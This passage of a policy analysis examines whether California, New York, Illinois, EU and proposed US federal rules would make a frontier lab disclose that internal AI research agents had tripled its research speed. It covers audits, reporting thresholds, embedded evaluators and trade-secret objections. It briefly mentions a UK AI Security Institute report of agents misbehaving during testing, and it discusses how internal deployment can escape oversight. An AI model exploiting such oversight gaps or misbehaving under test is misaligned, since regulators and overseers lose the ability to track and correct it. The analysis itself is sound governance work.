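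Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to send similar summaries to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). It also requires an annual independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first among American laws on large AI developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state agency and the attorney general also receive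 the report.

An auditor at the lab in the example would probably find out about the tripling, because without asking what staff use a model for, it is hard to check whether the lab reviewed it properly before using it extensively. But the audit report covers compliance, so the auditor could accurately write that the lab followed its procedures without mentioning the speed of its research.

This changes if the lab's own framework includes research speed. A tripling of research speed would probably cross the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. If a lab put such a threshold in the framework it publishes under these laws, an auditor would have to check whether the lab applied it, and California could fine the lab for ignoring it. A lab can therefore commit itself to more disclosure than the laws require. It can also withdraw the commitment, but SB 53 requires it to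 publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so outsiders would learn of the withdrawal.

### Does a lab's own use count in Europe?

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, examines how the act treats internal use. The act covers an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", which on a natural reading includes a lab's research agents. It exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and a lab might claim that exemption for agents that run experiments. Kwon and Casper think the claim should fail because the purpose of the work is a better commercial product, but the limits of the exemption are untested.

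A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details. Companies that sign it must assess serious risks throughout a model's life and update their Model Report, a detailed account of the model's capabilities and test results, when those capabilities change materially. The code's examples of what could trigger an update include access to more tools and an increase in inference. A lab that gave thousands of agents more of both would seem to need to update its report, but the lab itself decides whether a change is material.

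It's also unclear whether an internal model needs a Model Report. Kwon and Casper point out that the code requires one only when a company places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators would mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. But the act's introductory text also treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that it puts into service. If that includes the lab's own agents, the lab should have to submit a Model Report too. Until a regulator or court settles the point, labs have an incentive to choose the reading that requires less paperwork. Even a Model Report would describe what the model can do, and regulators would have to infer the pace of research from that.

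### Federal rules, past and proposed

In January 2024, the US government briefly used the Defense Production Act to gather information privately from frontier developers, under a 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked. It proposed a permanent reporting requirement that September but never finalised the rule, according to Fist and colleagues.

Several bills before Congress in the summer of 2026 would have restored some federal reporting. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, resembles the state laws. It would require developers to periodically send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks of internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights (the numbers that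 make up a trained model). Its main penalty for not complying is a ban on releasing the model, which would not deter a lab that wants to use the model only internally.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to addressing the question in the example. It would require a report on an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", the ability to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Research agents normally work on instructions, so a lab could argue that its agents had accelerated research only because somebody asked them to. If Congress wants reports on ordinary research automation, it should probably drop "when unprompted".

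| Instrument | What the government gets on internal use | What the public sees | Must the lab report the tripling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Summary of risk assessments, every three months or on the lab's schedule | The framework | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same, but any other schedule needs approval | The framework | No, unless the office adds the question |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar summaries and an annual audit | The framework and a redacted audit | No, unless the lab's framework covers it |
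| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Safety procedures and serious incidents, perhaps a Model Report | Little about internal models | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Summary of risk assessments | The framework | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Report on a model able to accelerate research | Reports go to the government | Perhaps, depending on "unprompted" |

### Three gaps, and what might close them

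Kwon and Casper trace these weaknesses to product regulation, in which a company develops something, has it checked and then sells it. They identify three gaps that arise when a company uses its own product.

One problem is that California and New York both refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it, so a lab can't tell from the law whether use by 50 researchers or 500 would qualify. Another is that the checks happen at fixed times while the model keeps changing. A lab might assess a model in January, then train it further every day and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March it may be a very different system, although no single change was big enough to report.

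This second gap is worse for the lab in the example because, at triple speed, it makes as much progress between quarterly summaries as it used to make in nine months. If it told California that it would report once a year, and the state accepted this as reasonable, it would make three years' worth of progress at its old pace between reports.

Regulators still lack information about internal models. Users, critics and rivals find faults in a released model, but regulators get no such signals about an internal one. Officials may have the power to demand documents and still not know what to ask for. New York's register lists the companies the state can ask, but not the models they are running.

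Employees could fill part of this gap. SB 53 protects those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. It also requires a channel for anonymous internal complaints, with monthly updates for the person who complained. Illinois has such a channel too, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mistakenly presents it as an improvement on California. Under either law, an engineer who knew only that research had become three times as fast would have no violation to report, and would have to argue that the speed itself was dangerous.

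Kwon and Casper discuss several remedies without endorsing any of them. A law could apply whenever a model does important work that the lab relies on, whatever the lab calls it. This fits the problem well, but depends on what the lab admits. A law could instead require a lab to report once a model's cumulative inference for internal work reaches a set limit.

An inference limit could trigger a report quickly. Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations and a lab's agents process a billion tokens a minute on a model with 200 billion parameters. At roughly two operations per parameter for each token, they use 4 × 10^20 operations a minute and reach the limit in about 17 days. If the count starts on 1 January, the lab would have to report before the end of the month. But agents summarising meetings would reach the limit just as fast as agents designing experiments, so the lab would also need to report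 what the agents were doing.

### Access by agreement

The best outside evidence on research speed so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which no law required. But when outside evaluation is most needed, because the findings are awkward for the company, an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill may lose access.

Some governments also get access to models for testing. The UK AI Security Institute tests models' cyber abilities and has reported an incident in which agents misbehaved during its testing. The US government has a 30-day early access programme for new models, which Fist and colleagues cite as a way to find and repair security flaws before attackers have the same capabilities. If the 30 days run up to a public release, the programme would not cover models that developers don't plan to release.

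Even unlimited testing would show only that a model could speed up a lab's work, not whether it had. If government testers found that a model could complete a day's engineering work, they would get the same result whether the lab had given the model to five people or to its whole research staff.

Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to place staff in frontier companies to follow their major research projects, internal deployments and attitudes to risk. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. An embedded evaluator could see a lab shift compute from customers to research agents in the week it happened, and ask the engineers why.

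An outside evaluator's usefulness depends on the terms they work under. One who sees only the data the company selects, or needs its permission to report a conclusion, adds little to the company's own announcements. Length of stay also matters, because identifying a tripling requires comparing the current pace with an earlier one. An evaluator who arrives in March needs reliable records from the previous year, while one who has been there since then can make the comparison directly.

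### What the Institute for Progress would have labs publish

Fist and colleagues were responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. They consider the risks uncertain but serious enough to prepare for, and their proposals begin with getting better information.

Fist and colleagues want labs to publish a long list of figures, many of them close to the measures that Chan and colleagues and Toner and colleagues had already proposed. Some of these figures would answer the question in the example almost directly, such as how quickly each company's models are improving and how much of the improvement comes from better algorithms, better data or more training. Fist and colleagues find that American law requires little public disclosure of any of this.

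Despite that, they oppose mandatory disclosure of these figures. They would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave, and leave the rest to pressure from employees and industry bodies. This fits their general rule that policies should impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small, and should avoid creating regulatory systems that somebody could misuse.

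Voluntary disclosure is least reliable when it matters most, because a lab that has tripled its research speed may have a lot to lose by publishing, while a lab working at the usual pace loses nothing. It also fits poorly with the report's own plan for pacing. Under that plan, experts would set thresholds for dangerous research automation in advance, and once a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety work or to products. But the government can't respond to a crossing it doesn't know about, and a voluntary system lets the lab keep it secret. CAISI's embedded staff might supply the missing information, but only at companies that let them in.

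### Trade secrets and other objections

Labs' most serious objection to disclosure is commercial. Their methods are expensive to develop, and what they tell the government may leak or come out through a public records request. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it redacted METR's findings on what was driving its speed-up. This is a good argument for keeping a training method secret, but a weaker one for keeping the speed-up itself secret, because a rival who learns that a lab has tripled its pace still doesn't know how. The rival does learn that it can be done, which is somewhat useful and may intensify the race.

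Fist and colleagues think these concerns are manageable. They expect leading labs in the United States and China to already know most of the general technical facts, and they think the public interest in each company's research automation outweighs its commercial sensitivity. They make an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

Confidential reporting is the usual compromise, and legislators accepted it in the three state laws. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators have long handled sensitive company information. They suggest that labs send regulators the underlying test data and methods as well as a summary, so that somebody can check the claims. Holding this material would make government files a more attractive target for spies, so the state agencies that now receive the summaries would need much better security before accepting it.

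Confidential disclosures leave the public uninformed, so an agency might publish an industry average. With so few labs, an average does little to hide each lab's figure, and statistical offices suppress some totals for the same reasons. If three labs' research has sped up by an average of 2.0 times, a lab whose own figure is 1.2 can calculate that the other two average 2.4. If it can make a good guess at one of their figures, it can also estimate the other.

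An agency could reveal less by announcing only that at least one large developer had passed a fixed threshold, such as a doubling. Rivals would probably guess which developer it was, but they wouldn't learn the size of its lead. The public would know the most important fact, and legislators could decide whether to ask for more.

Small companies and universities have reason to worry about the burden of reporting, since a law with a poorly chosen threshold might make researchers file reports on harmless experiments. But the main duties in the state laws apply only above $500 million in revenue, and the largest labs already track much of what a regulator would want, judging by the figures OpenAI and Anthropic published in September. Continuous logs or frequent inspections would increase the burden steeply, so it makes sense to begin with figures that labs already collect.

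The objection that such estimates give false precision is harder to answer. If a lab's estimate were as uncertain as METR's for Anthropic, a reported tripling could mean anything from 2 times to 4.5 times. Even the low end of that range would be a very large change for a government to miss. But if officials treated the reported figure as exact, they could act too early or too late, and a lab could choose whichever method gave the more convenient answer. A regulator should therefore ask for a range and the method behind it, along with simpler quantities such as the compute used by internal agents. SB 53 already protects statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a lab would face little legal risk from an honest estimate that turned out to be wrong.

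Officials may not understand what they receive. METR's specialists had months of access to Anthropic and still changed their minds several times about what might slow its research down, and an emergency management office with only a short summary will do worse. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and had earlier recommended a staff of 184. That would help at the federal level, but summaries in California and Illinois would still go to emergency management agencies that mostly do other work. New York has a dedicated office for its summaries.

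A shortage of expertise is a poor reason for regulators to delay collecting figures from labs. If they start only once they suspect an acceleration, they will have no earlier figures for comparison and will have to accept the lab's own account of how fast it was progressing before. Reports collected in 2027 could still serve as a baseline in 2029, even if nobody can interpret them properly when they arrive.
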